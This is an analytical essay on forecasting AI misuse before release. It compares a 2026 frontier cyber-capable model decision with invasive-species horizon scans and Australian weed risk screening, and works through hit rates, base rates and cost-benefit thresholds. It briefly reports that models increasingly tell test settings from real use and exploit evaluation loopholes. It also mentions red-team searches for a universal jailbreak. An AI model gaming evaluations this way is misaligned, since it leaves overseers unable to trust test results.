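# How well can misuse of new AI capabilities be anticipated before release?

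## What counts as foreseeing a misuse?

Misuse of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is its use by a person or group to cause harm, for example by committing fraud, carrying out a cyberattack or making a weapon. This excludes accidents and cases in which a model acts wrongly by itself. Developers, government institutes and outside experts try to anticipate misuse before release, which is when people outside the developer gain access to a model, either through a service or by downloading its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The evidence is usually limited. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. Good forecasts would ease this dilemma, but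 whether past forecasts were good depends partly on what counts as a correct one.

### A release decision

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. In tests the model had found zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all of them without human steering. In the system card, the developer's report on a model's tests and risks at release, Anthropic wrote that these abilities "could, if broadly available, also accelerate offensive exploitation". It therefore gave the model only to organisations that would use it for defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions over 40 further organisations that maintain critical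 software.

Anthropic's safety policy did not require this decision. Some observers also doubted the motive, including the security technologist Bruce Schneier, who called the announcement "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. A company that gains publicity from an alarming forecast is hardly neutral, though its forecast may still be right.

The decision did not last long. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, and described the model's new safeguards as robust enough for general use. These include classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to a weaker model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026),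 the company offered a public version less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

### Four levels of foresight

Whether Anthropic foresaw the misuse it feared depends on what foresight has to include. It helps to separate four levels, roughly in order of difficulty:

1. Naming: someone describes the kind of misuse in advance.
2. Ranking: someone places it above or below other threats, or gives it a probability.
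3. Timing: someone gets right, at least roughly, when it will happen and on what scale.
4. Preparing: someone acts on the forecast early enough to prevent or reduce the harm.

Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman proposed a similar scheme for business leaders facing predictable surprises. West, in *Best In Brief*, summarises it as recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation. Timing should be considered separately here because a release decision has a date.

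Naming a misuse in advance is informative only if the prediction is specific enough to turn out wrong. An expert who lists "fraud, hacking, propaganda, harassment, weapons" has covered nearly any misuse that could follow, so no later event can prove the list wrong, and it doesn't help anyone decide which safeguard to build. Naming a misuse also takes little foresight when the idea is already familiar. By April 2026, people had long expected criminals to use AI for hacking, and Bengio and colleagues had reported two months earlier that criminals and state-associated groups were already doing it. The organisers of a yearly scan for emerging conservation problems reached a related view after ten years. In the Applied Ecologists blog's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019), they wrote that their most successful entries were often specific, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic,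 rather than general questions that many people had already heard of.

Ranking possible misuses commits a forecaster to more than naming them does. Anthropic in effect ranked cyberattacks first, because it held the model back over that danger. It judged the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons, with safeguards in place, "very low but not negligible". It judged the risk from novel ones low, with substantial uncertainty, even under general release. These rankings are in words, and nobody can check "very low" against events the way they can check "2%". Naming misuses without ranking them can also leave a developer unready. OpenAI later reported that it had anticipated some kinds of misuse of its early language model GPT-3 but had not expected them to be so common.

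Anthropic made a forecast about timing in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June. It expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. Three months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in its *Safety overview* (2026), meaning that, if suitably equipped, the model can discover unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out new attacks on them with little human direction. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that OpenAI planned to keep the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers at first. One competitor therefore released such a model sooner than Anthropic forecast, and did so with safeguards. The forecast that many competitors would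 have one could still come true by June 2027.

Even a full success there would mean foreseeing a capability, which is not the same as foreseeing its misuse. Anthropic was much vaguer about the attacks themselves. It wrote that they could occur "much more often, and in much more unpredictable forms", giving no number and conceding that their form is hard to foresee.

Preparing is the level that matters most to potential victims. Anthropic gave defenders a head start, and by early June its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic said the bottleneck was verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws rather than finding them. A correct warning with a few months' notice may therefore still come too late for organisations that need longer to repair their software.

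A case from ecology went better. In 2013 a British panel placed the Asian hornet among its ten highest-risk future invaders (Roy, Peyton and colleagues, 2014, *Horizon scanning for invasive alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity*). According to the *Horizon Scanning Brief Report* (2025), Britain then added the hornet to its alert list, set up surveillance and encouraged the public to report sightings. Britain recorded its first Asian hornet in 2016 and has recorded more every year since, but early detection and rapid response have kept the species from establishing itself.

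Successful prevention makes forecasts harder to score. The hornet did arrive, so the forecast of its arrival counts as correct. If border controls had stopped every hornet, the same forecast would look like a false alarm. AI safeguards create the same problem because, if they work, the misuse that justified them never appears in the record.

### Three ways of producing a forecast

Horizon scanning is a structured search, usually by a panel of experts, for threats that have not yet arrived. It produces a ranked list, ideally with a date by which the threats should appear. The British panel listed species likely to arrive, establish themselves and harm native wildlife within ten years. Its members had intended to rank every species individually, but soon agreed that this was unachievable and grouped species into bands of ranks, such as 2–10 and 11–20.

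Expert elicitation is a set procedure for drawing probabilities or rankings from experts and combining them. The best-known version is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the answers, often with the reasons behind them, and the experts revise their own answers in one or more further rounds. Anonymity should make it easier to disagree with a famous colleague or to change one's mind without losing face. The British ecologists instead used open argument and majority voting. Some elicitations also recruit superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts. The results also give some indication of how far the experts disagree.

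A red team acts as an adversary to find out what a real one could do. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a general method of bypassing the model's safeguards. They found none in over 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief initial test. A red team's success proves that something is possible, while a failure proves only that the team did not manage it in the time it had. Neither result shows how likely a real adversary is to try.

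Developers also run uplift trials, which measure how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the tools they already have, and automated tests, which score the model on fixed tasks. Both concern what the model makes possible, so forecasting misuse still requires judging who would want to misuse it. The tests have also become harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Anthropic acknowledged that late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model.

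### Scoring a list

In an invented example of scoring a forecast, a panel considers 200 possible threats and lists the ten that worry it most. Over the following years, four of those ten occur, and so do six that it left off the list.

| | Occurred | Did not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Not on the list | 6 | 184 | 190 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The hit rate is the share of listed threats that then occurred, which here is 4 out of 10, or 40%. Coverage is the share of the threats that occurred which had been on the list, also 4 out of 10. The two figures match only because the list is as long as the number of threats that occurred. A poor list can look good if only one figure is quoted. A panel that listed all 200 threats would reach 100% coverage with a hit rate of 5%, and a panel that listed a single near-certain threat could have a hit rate of 100%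 with coverage of 10%.

A hit rate also needs to be compared with the base rate, which is how often the harmful case occurs in the whole group under judgment. Here it is 10 out of 200, or 5%. Ten threats picked at random would have produced half a hit on average, so the panel's four hits were eight times better than chance. With a base rate of 35%, random picks would have averaged 3.5 hits, and the same four hits would be barely better than chance.

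This calculation is simple for an invented panel, but for AI misuse the equivalent of the 184 in the table is hard to count, because nobody has a list of every misuse that could have happened and did not. Ecologists can start with a finite set of known species, and the British panel considered 591 of them. Researchers can sometimes calculate the hit rate and coverage of an AI forecast, but they can seldom say how much better than chance it was.

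Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If the panel had given each of its ten threats a 40% chance, four occurrences would be a perfect match, and if it had said 90%, it would have been badly overconfident. But ten cases are too few to test calibration well. Even if each threat had only a 20% chance, four or more would occur about one time in eight, assuming the threats were independent. A forecast can also be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide which threats to prepare for. This would be true of a forecaster who gave each of 200 threats a 5% chance if ten of them occurred.

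### Why invasive species and biosecurity

The record of AI misuse forecasts goes back only to about 2018. Two other fields have faced a comparable task for longer, and each provides something that the AI record lacks.

Invasion ecology has dated lists and arrivals that can be counted, such as a hornet caught in a trap at a known place and date. *Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach* (Peyton, Rorke and colleagues, 2026) checked which species on the 2013 British list had arrived after ten years. It reports that no earlier study had systematically assessed the method, so even in this field forecasting was far more common than checking the forecasts. Forecasting invasions resembles forecasting AI misuse in some respects. A threat often exists somewhere else before it arrives, and prevention costs far less than control afterwards. A developer that has published a model's weights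 cannot recall the copies, much as a country can rarely remove a species that has spread.

Unlike hornets, people who misuse AI can study the watch list and deliberately choose another route. Misuse is also harder to count, because the people responsible hide it and the victims of a fraud or an intrusion may never learn that an AI model was used.

Biosecurity, the field that guards against dangerous pathogens and their use as weapons, faces intelligent adversaries who conceal their work and can choose their methods with the defenders' expectations in mind. Serious attacks are also so rare that a forecaster may not see enough of them in a whole career to calculate a meaningful hit rate. The gravest AI misuse is much like this, but everyday misuse such as spam and fraud is common and produces evidence within weeks.

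AI changes faster than either field. The British ecologists looked ten years ahead, while Anthropic's forecast about its competitors covered at most one year, and the company's own position on general release changed in about two months. Short horizons let people check forecasts sooner, but they also mean the model may be obsolete by the time the check is done.

A developer that offers its model as a service can also monitor use. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to defend against new kinds of attack that span many requests, and it can change its safeguards after release. Adversaries can respond just as fast, because another jailbreak attempt takes little effort, and Anthropic expects them to be motivated to try. The record from ecology may therefore make AI misuse seem easier to forecast than it is, since people who misuse AI react to what defenders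 do. The record from biosecurity may be too pessimistic for a developer that can watch misuse begin and intervene, though a developer loses most of that ability once people can download the weights.

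## How many invasive species did a horizon scan foresee?

The 2013 British horizon scan is a rare test of whether experts can name harmful arrivals in advance. By the end of 2022, 31 of the 92 listed species had arrived, including 90% of the top ten but only about 24% of the lowest-ranked species. The share of actual arrivals that the scan had listed varies almost as widely, depending on which unlisted arrivals count as misses.

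### From 591 candidates to 92

Roy and colleagues divided 28 specialists into five groups covering plants, vertebrates, land invertebrates, freshwater invertebrates and marine species. Over three months, each group searched the literature and drew on its members' knowledge to find species that might reach Great Britain within ten years, establish self-sustaining populations in the wild and harm native wildlife. The groups also noted how each species would probably travel, for example in ballast water, through the pet trade or in a shipment of timber.

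Each species then received scores from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely) for arrival, establishment and harmful impact. Multiplying these gave an overall score of up to 125. The quagga mussel, a freshwater species from the region around the Black and Caspian Seas, scored 125, and the Asian hornet scored 5 × 5 × 4 = 100. Keeping only the species that scored at least 3 on all three measures cut the 591 candidates to 245.

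The total score combines how likely a species is to arrive with how much damage it would do. The emerald ash borer, a beetle that has killed millions of trees in the United States, scored only 3 for arrival but still reached the top 30 because the panel gave it 5 for establishment and 4 for impact. It had not appeared in Britain by 2025, according to UKCEH (2025), the ecology institute that led the scans. If the scan is judged only by which species arrived, the beetle counts as a false alarm, even though the panel never rated its arrival as very likely.

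In April 2013 the experts met for two days in Wallingford, Oxfordshire. On the first day the group leaders reviewed one another's lists so that a 4 from the botanists would mean roughly the same as a 4 from the marine biologists. Everyone else joined on the second day, when the groups could add species they had overlooked or drop ones that had recently become established. The experts then settled the combined list in a final two-hour session. Discussion could overrule the scores. Rough agar weed, a Pacific seaweed, had the same total as the hornet, but the panel placed it two bands lower, in ranks 21–30. It turned up that same year and has since become established.

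The quagga mussel ranked first on the final list, followed by species in bands 2–10, 11–20 and 21–30 and then an unranked group of medium-risk species. Roy and colleagues gave the total as 93 species but named only 92.

They also narrowed the question by leaving out microorganisms, plants already growing in British gardens, species likely to spread naturally from their native range, and harm to the economy or human health. They listed only species with good evidence of damage to biodiversity. The list has no parasitoids, insects whose young feed on and kill other insects, because that evidence was lacking. "Lack of information does not denote absence of threat", they wrote. These limits made the task manageable but meant the panel would miss some threats.

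### What arrived

Peyton and colleagues searched national databases and the literature for records of the 92 species up to the end of 2022. For animals, arrival meant entering the wild, so a raccoon in a zoo did not count.

| Rank in 2013 | Species listed | Arrived | Hit rate | Established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 9 | 90% | 2 |
| 11–20 | 10 | 3 | 30% | 1 |
| 21–30 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 2 |
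| 31–92 | 62 | 15 | 24% | 4 |
| All | 92 | 31 | 34% | 9 |

Of the 20 highest-ranked species, 60% arrived, as did 53% of the top 30. The only species in the top ten that did not arrive was the round goby, a fish. Peyton and colleagues give 25% for the lowest band, but 15 out of 62 is closer to 24%.

Luck is unlikely to explain how many of the top ten species arrived. Fewer than one in 5,000 random draws of ten species from the 92 would include nine or more of the 31 arrivals. Below the top ten, the ranking is much less informative. Slightly fewer species arrived from ranks 11–20 than from ranks 21–30, and with ten species in a band, a single arrival shifts the rate by ten percentage points.

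The arrival scores allow a rough check of calibration. The panel gave 46 species the maximum arrival score of 5, meaning "very likely", and 22 of them (48%) arrived within the decade. Of the other 46 species, nine (20%) arrived. The scores therefore separated likelier arrivals from less likely ones, but someone who read "very likely" as a probability of 80% or 90% would have greatly overestimated how many of the top-scoring species would arrive.

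The hit rate also differed between groups of species. Seven of the nine land invertebrates arrived, against ten of 22 vertebrates, seven of 20 marine species, five of 23 plants and two of 18 freshwater invertebrates. Peyton and colleagues suggest that some land invertebrates spread easily, and that people record wildlife on land more often than in fresh water. The hit rate therefore depends partly on how many people are looking in each habitat.

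Roy, Bacher and colleagues (2018) noted in *Developing a list of invasive alien species likely to threaten biodiversity* that seven of the top ten species appeared within two years of the list's publication, including the quagga mussel in October 2014. Of all 31 arrivals, 17 were first reported in 2013, 2014 or 2015. The panel was asked to look ten years ahead, but it did best with species that were already close to arriving.

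### What the panel missed

The national database of non-native species showed another 112 arrivals between 2013 and 2022, none of them on the list. If all of these count as misses, the panel foresaw 31 of 143 arrivals, or 22%.

That figure understates how well the panel did, because the panel was looking only for harmful species and most newly arrived species do little damage. Peyton and colleagues made a quick, preliminary review of the 112 and judged that 24 may harm biodiversity. They were unsure about another 22. Counting only the 24 as misses gives a coverage of 31 out of 55, or 56%. Adding the uncertain ones gives 31 out of 77, or 40%.

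The count of 24 can be checked against one outside figure. According to the Biological Records Centre's *Documenting non-native species in Great Britain* (2019), about 15% of new arrivals threaten biodiversity and ecosystems. At that rate, roughly 17 of the 112 would be harmful, and the share that the panel named would rise to about 65%. The review of the actual species is probably the better guide, even though it was quick and used information that the panel did not have in 2013. Overall, the panel seems to have named around half of the potentially harmful species that arrived.

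The famous 90% refers to the nine species from the top ten that arrived, but those nine make up only 16% of the 55. A government that had prepared only for the top ten would have had no plan for most of the potentially harmful newcomers. An AI developer that builds safeguards against a short list of feared misuses takes the same kind of risk, and a high hit rate on that list would not show how many other misuses the developer had missed.

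Peyton and colleagues offer four possible reasons why the panel missed species that it might have listed:

- no information was available on their impacts;
- no information was available on how they might travel;
- nobody knew that people were trading them;
- the panel had no specialist in that group of organisms.

All four concern missing knowledge. None covers a species that the experts discussed and wrongly dismissed, which must be possible when a panel considers 591 candidates and lists 92. Peyton and colleagues do not report how many of the 499 species set aside later arrived, and the dataset they published alongside the paper covers only the 92. That number would help identify the right remedy. If the panel had considered and rejected most of the 24 potentially harmful arrivals, it needed better judgement or a longer list. If it had never considered most of them, it needed a wider search.

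The count of unlisted arrivals still puts a lower bound on how well the panel did. If all 112 had been among the 499 rejected candidates, 22% of the rejected species would have arrived, against 34% of the listed ones. So if the count of 112 is reasonably complete, the panel did better than a random choice from its own candidates by a factor of at least 1.4. The true factor is probably much larger, because it is very unlikely that all 112 were candidates: the panel was collecting harmful species, and 66 of the 112 appear harmless.

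A wider search has limits too. Hulme (2024), in *Trouble on the horizon*, objects that exercises of this type usually start from databases of species already known to be invasive somewhere, while many new arrivals have no such history. Hulme, who co-authored the European Union's 2018 scan, also denies that these exercises are horizon scans, a term he reserves for the search for weak signals at the margins of current thinking. Peyton and colleagues partly agree. They expect scans to improve as data accumulate, but think it unlikely that any scan will predict every arrival.

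### Did the scan succeed?

Peyton and colleagues conclude that horizon scanning is a "rapid, affordable and successful" way to predict the arrival of high-risk species. "Rapid" and "affordable" are easy to accept, at least from the funder's perspective. The experts donated their time, so the direct costs were little more than travel and subsistence. But for a similar scan of 13 UK Overseas Territories, the donated time was worth almost £1 million.

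"Successful" is harder to judge, because the panel forecast that its species would arrive, establish themselves and do harm, and Peyton and colleagues tested only arrival. Nine of the 31 species have established populations. Britain eradicated another three according to the results section (the Asian longhorn beetle, the American water-milfoil and the Asian hornet), or four according to the discussion section. So only 12 or 13 of the 92 listed species, about one in seven, established themselves or needed eradication. Four of the nine established species are plants, for which Peyton and colleagues counted arrival in the wild as establishment, because a single visit rarely shows whether a plant population will last.

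Some populations may need longer than ten years to establish, so a low rate of establishment does not show that the forecasts were wrong. Oxford ragwort, for example, escaped from a botanic garden in the 1700s but began to spread widely only in the mid-1900s. But nobody has yet shown how much harm the 31 arrivals have done, though harm was the reason for making the list.

Observers had already recorded 19 of the 31 arriving species in Britain before 2013, though none had become established. The clearest example is the raccoon, which people in Britain keep as a pet. Pet raccoons sometimes escape, and records from the wild go back to the 1970s. Predicting another sighting within ten years therefore took little foresight, though the warning that raccoons might one day breed may still have had merit. If only the 12 species new to Britain count as hits, coverage against the 24 potentially harmful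 misses falls from 56% to a third (12 of 36). This is a severe way to count, because some of the 24 may also have had earlier records.

A few of the hits are open to dispute. Peyton and colleagues count the veined rapa whelk, a predatory sea snail, as having arrived in 2015, but UKCEH described it ten years later as "not yet recorded in Britain". They also count the Asian longhorn beetle among the eradicated arrivals, but UKCEH wrote that it had come in with imported wood and had not been recorded in the wild. Without these two species, the hit rate would be 80% for the top ten, 50% for the top 20 and 32% overall. The lionfish is listed as an arrival on the basis of one sighting of an animal that nobody caught or identified to species. Arrivals are mostly easy to count compared with AI misuse, but UKCEH, which ran the scan, has still published two different answers for the same animal.

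Fifteen of the original paper's 27 authors were also among the 43 who checked its forecasts, and where possible the same experts led the review of each group. Peyton and colleagues defend this as a way of keeping the standards consistent, and they asked additional experts to look over the results. I doubt the overlap changed the overall picture, since most of the records are public, but it could matter in borderline cases, such as whether an unidentified lionfish counts.

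Putting a species on the list also makes people more likely to notice it. The public was already looking out for the Asian hornet, and the Biological Records Centre and its partners aimed to respond to suspected sightings within 24 hours. Most reports were of the native European hornet. *Predictions to prevent arrival of invasive non-native species* counts only 13 confirmed sightings in England by 2018, even though the number of reports was growing. Few unlisted species get such attention. The greater white-toothed shrew reached Britain before 2015, but nobody identified it until 2022, from a photograph of one that a cat had killed. The database therefore probably misses some unlisted arrivals, which would make the true coverage lower than the calculated one.

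The most serious gap in the check is that Peyton and colleagues did not compare the panel with a naive forecast. Anyone could have listed harmful species already seen in Britain or common in neighbouring countries, without a workshop. Such a list might have done well, since both features were associated with arrival, and all but one of the 31 species had earlier records from Britain or nearby countries. Perhaps the experts improved greatly on that simple rule, particularly in choosing the top ten. Until someone scores both lists, the check shows that the panel's ranking contained real information, but not that the experts' deliberation supplied it.

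The benefits of acting on the list are equally hard to isolate. In *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins*, Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers rarely compare invasion policy tools with what would have happened without action. By 2023, for example, Britain had recorded the hornet 118 times and destroyed 109 nests, and the hornet had still not established itself. But it had been spreading through France since 2004, and British officials had co-ordinated contingency plans after a warning from France before Roy and colleagues published their list. The scan may have strengthened Britain's response, but Britain would probably have responded in some way without it.

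### The repeat scans and other countries' lists

Experts repeated the British scan in December 2019 and March 2025. In their brief report on the 2025 scan, Roy and colleagues describe several changes to the 2013 method. The groups now stated how confident they were in each total and also scored harm to the economy and human health. They considered species in gardens, zoos and fish farms, as the 2014 paper had recommended for plants. As a result, the top 20 includes wireplant, an ornamental climber that has escaped into the wild near the coast.

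The new list is longer, with 145 species in bands of 1–20, 21–50 and 51–145. It has no separate top ten, so nobody will be able to repeat the comparison that produced the 90%. At least six of the 2025 top 20 have already been found in the wild in Britain, including the raccoon, the hornet and the pink salmon, which is present in at least 20 rivers. A check in 2035 will therefore have to test whether species have established themselves, because counting the arrival of those already here as a successful forecast would be meaningless.

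Repeating the scan also lets a panel correct its earlier scores. In 2019 the American bullfrog scored the maximum of 5 for arrival. In 2025 the experts lowered this to 4 because an EU-wide ban on selling bullfrogs had closed the pet-trade route, and they left it out of the top 20. Peyton and colleagues recommend a new scan every five years.

The 2025 panel also called for a critical review of species that had arrived without appearing on any earlier list, such as the blood cockle, a shellfish. A review could establish whether earlier panels had rejected these species or never thought of them. It may not solve the problem Hulme identified, because the 2025 search criteria still include a documented history of invasion in a similar climate. The experts were also unsure whether British seas would be warm enough for Asian fan weed, an invasive seaweed, even with climate change, and put it in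 the top 20 because they could not rule it out.

Other countries have adopted the method, sometimes with changes. The European Union's 2018 scan added a fourth score, for spread, which raised the maximum total to 625. It narrowed 329 candidate species to 66. Some species on other national lists have since arrived. Cyprus has recorded at least four from its 2017 and 2019 lists, including the tiger mosquito and the little fire ant. Ireland has recorded two from its 2017 list, the Chinese mitten crab and the quagga mussel. Italy has also recorded two from its list, a sea squirt in the Venice lagoon in 2021 and the quagga mussel in Lake Garda in 2022.

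Peyton and colleagues take these arrivals as further evidence that the method is useful. The arrivals are encouraging, but Peyton and colleagues don't report the length of each list or the number of unlisted species that arrived, so readers can't calculate the share of listed species that arrived or the share of arriving species that were listed. In most countries, a few species from a list of several dozen plausible invaders would arrive even if the experts had ranked them badly.

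## How useful is a good screening test when harmful cases are rare?

When a plant importer applies to bring in a named species, an official must admit or refuse it before anyone has seen how it behaves in the new country. That decision is the closest ecological match to deciding whether to release an AI model. It is a closer match than the work of the British panel of 2013, which looked for species that nobody had asked to bring in. Australia's test for plant imports does well in trials, but most of the plants it keeps out would probably have done no harm, because few introduced plants become weeds. Refusing them can still be worthwhile if the few that do become weeds would cause enough damage.

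### How the Australian test works

Before 1996 Australia checked proposed imports against a list of prohibited plants. A government review found that this did too little to stop new weeds, according to the Department of Agriculture's *Development of the Weed Risk Assessment system*. Under rules issued in 1998, importers could instead bring in only species on a permitted list, and a new species could join the list only if an assessment found it unlikely to become a weed.

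Paul Pheloung designed that assessment, the Weed Risk Assessment, while working for Western Australia's agriculture department. According to the Department of Agriculture's *Weed Risk Assessment system*, assessors answer up to 49 questions about a plant's history, undesirable traits and biology. The questions include whether the plant is a weed elsewhere, whether Australia's climate suits it, whether it smothers other plants and whether its seeds survive passage through an animal's gut. Most answers add or subtract one point. A plant that scores below 1 may enter, and one that scores above 6 may not.

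Plants that score from 1 to 6 are rated "evaluate further." They stay out in the meantime, and officials tell the importer what information is missing, according to the Department of Agriculture's *Weed risk assessments frequently asked questions*. The importer is therefore refused at first, but new evidence may change the decision.

The scoring also favours caution. Smith (1999), in *Studies on Weed Risk Assessment*, calculated that most plants proposed for import start with about five points against them, because they suit the climate and people will spread them on purpose. To be accepted, such a plant needs at least five more reassuring answers than worrying ones on the remaining questions. Climate questions left blank score the maximum number of points.

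### How accurate it is

Researchers have tried the test in New Zealand, Hawaii and other Pacific islands, the Czech Republic, Japan's Bonin Islands and Florida. In *Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies*, Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues (2008) found that, averaged across these places and Australia, the test correctly rejected 90% of major invaders and accepted 70% of non-invaders.

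Many of those wrongful refusals were undecided cases. *Predicting Invasive Plants in Florida Using the Australian Weed Risk Assessment*, by largely the same team, assessed 158 species and added a second, shorter screen for plants that the main test left undecided. Together, the two tests accepted 73% of the non-invaders, wrongly refused 8% and left 19% undecided. The rate of wrongful refusal is therefore 8%, or 27% if undecided plants count as refused, as they should under Australia's rules.

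These trials may also overstate the test's accuracy. Lonsdale (2010), in *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways*, notes that researchers often build and evaluate a screening system with the same group of species, many of them already known as serious weeds. They also tend to describe plants as they grow in the invaded country, whereas a real assessor has to judge a plant from its native range, where pests and diseases hold it back. A plant that counts as harmless today may also start to spread a century from now.

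Smith found that one measure of the test's accuracy was 85% when a panel of weed specialists decided which species were weeds, but 76% when Smith used published lists. The test also did worse on some plant families. It accepted none of the harmless grasses or daisies, though the sample contained few of them, and it rejected only 40% of the weedy legumes. These errors matter in practice because importers often want grasses and legumes for pasture.

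Much of the test's accuracy may come from a few questions. In *Risk Analysis of Invasive Species*, Lodge and colleagues (2016) describe a much simpler rule that was tested on 154 freshwater fish species introduced to the continental United States. The rule used only climate match and each species' record of invasion elsewhere. It would have flagged 74% of the species that went on to have major impacts, but only 16% of those that failed to establish and 22% of those that established without doing harm. This suggests that a similarly simple rule would also be a serious competitor to the British horizon scan.

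### The base-rate objection

Smith's main criticism would apply even if every accuracy figure were correct. Weeds made up 77% of the 370 species used to test the Australian system, but they make up a much smaller share of real import applications. When harmful cases are rare, even a small error rate among the many harmless plants produces more false alarms than there are weeds. Smith, Lonsdale and Jim Fortune published this argument in 1999 in *When to ignore advice*.

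In an illustrative example, importers propose 1,000 plants, of which 2% are harmful. The test flags 90% of the harmful plants and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The test's coverage is 90%, because it flags 18 of the 20 harmful plants. Its hit rate is only 18 out of 116, or about 16%, so roughly five of every six refusals are mistakes. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the coverage and *f* the share of harmless plants wrongly flagged, then:

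hit rate = *bc* ÷ (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When the base rate is low, the false-flag rate *f* affects the hit rate much more than the coverage *c* does. Raising coverage from 90% to 100% would raise the hit rate only from 16% to 17%, while halving the false-flag rate to 5% would raise it to 27%.

Smith's example used the same 2% base rate and a test that was 85% accurate for both weeds and non-weeds. Only 17 of the 164 refused plants were weeds. For more than half of them to be weeds, the test would have to be more than 98% accurate for both groups.

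The test is still informative. In the example, a flagged plant is almost eight times as likely to be harmful as a plant picked at random, and an unflagged one is about one-ninth as likely. Lonsdale uses the base rate to reconcile ecologists who report impressive accuracy with those who call it futile to predict invasions. Both can be right, because the first group is describing how the test performs on known weeds and the second how often its warnings are correct.

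### When refusal still pays

A low hit rate is acceptable if each hit prevents enough harm. Let *B* be the benefit of admitting a harmless plant and *H* the net harm of admitting a harmful one. Refusing all 116 flagged plants gives up 98*B* and avoids 18*H*. Refusing them is therefore better than admitting them when *H* is more than about 5.4 times *B* (98 ÷ 18).

With the same illustrative figures, the test result changes the best decision only if the harm is between 5.4 and 441 times the benefit. Below that range, an official should admit even the flagged plants. Above it, the official should refuse the unflagged plants as well, because 2 of those 884 are harmful (882 ÷ 2 = 441). Without a test, the official would have to admit or refuse all 1,000 plants together, and should refuse them only if the harm is more than 49 times the benefit.

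Springborn, Schmidt and Drake (2011) derive an equivalent rule in *Cost-sensitive risk assessment for invasive plants in the United States*. They would refuse a plant when its probability of becoming invasive exceeds the benefit of trading it divided by the loss from an invasion. They do not subtract the trade benefit from the loss, so the threshold in the example becomes 116 ÷ 18, or 6.4. Both methods give the same decision.

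They also estimate that a traded plant species brings the United States $281,000 to $410,000 in benefits, and that an invasive one causes losses of $6.4 million to $9.3 million. Expected losses therefore exceed expected benefits once the chance that a plant is invasive rises above about 4%. If the estimates are sound, an official would be right to turn away a plant with a 95% chance of being harmless.

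Australian officials do not make this calculation for each plant. The department says it cannot consider economic benefits in a science-based assessment of weed risk, and that this is consistent with its international obligations. But a fixed cut-off still implies a judgment about how much lost trade is acceptable to avoid weeds.

### The cost-benefit reply

Economists have found that screening for invasive species can produce a net gain despite false alarms. Keller, Lodge and Finnoff (2007), in *Risk assessment for invasive species produces net bioeconomic benefits*, studied Australia's ornamental plant trade over periods of 10 to 500 years and found that screening left the country better off. Springborn and colleagues estimated a net gain of $100,000 to $140,000 for each plant species screened in the United States, even though their statistical model caught only 59% of the weeds and wrongly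 flagged 23% of the other plants. *Risk assessments to block invasive wildlife pay off, study shows*, from UC Davis, describes a study of imported reptiles and amphibians that found gains of about $54,000 to $141,000 per species.

The Australian result is more convincing because some of its assumptions work against screening. Lodge told the trade newsletter Land Letter that the team had used very low estimates of damage and probably high estimates of the plants' benefits. The damage estimates covered mainly herbicide spending and left out costs such as lost recreation (O'Donnell 2006, *More aggressive import screening is cost-effective, says study*).

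The result also depends on other assumptions. Screening has to be cheap, and in Australia it cost less than $300,000, compared with just over $2 billion of damage from invasive plants. Invasive plants have to do lasting damage, so that one correct refusal saves money for decades. Refusing a harmless plant also has to cost little. Lodge and colleagues argue that an additional species adds very little to the total value of trade, presumably because a gardener who cannot buy one shrub will buy another.

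The base rate matters most, and estimates of it vary widely. A rule of thumb that Smith cites implies that about 0.1% of all imported plants become pests. Smith thought a rate of 2% to 5.6% was more likely for plants introduced on purpose, because people help them establish. Keller and colleagues used 5.4% (unrelated to the ratio of 5.4 above). Of 463 grasses and legumes that Australia introduced as tropical pasture, 13% became weeds.

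The next table applies the illustrative test to each of these base rates, with coverage fixed at 90%. It shows the hit rate and, in brackets, how many times larger the harm must be than the benefit for refusal to be worthwhile. The last column uses 30%, the average share of non-invaders that the real test did not accept.

| Base rate | 10% of harmless plants flagged | 30% of harmless plants flagged |
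|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% (111 times) | 0.3% (333 times) |
| 2% | 16% (5.4 times) | 6% (16 times) |
| 5.4% | 34% (1.9 times) | 15% (5.8 times) |
| 13% | 57% (0.7 times) | 31% (2.2 times) |

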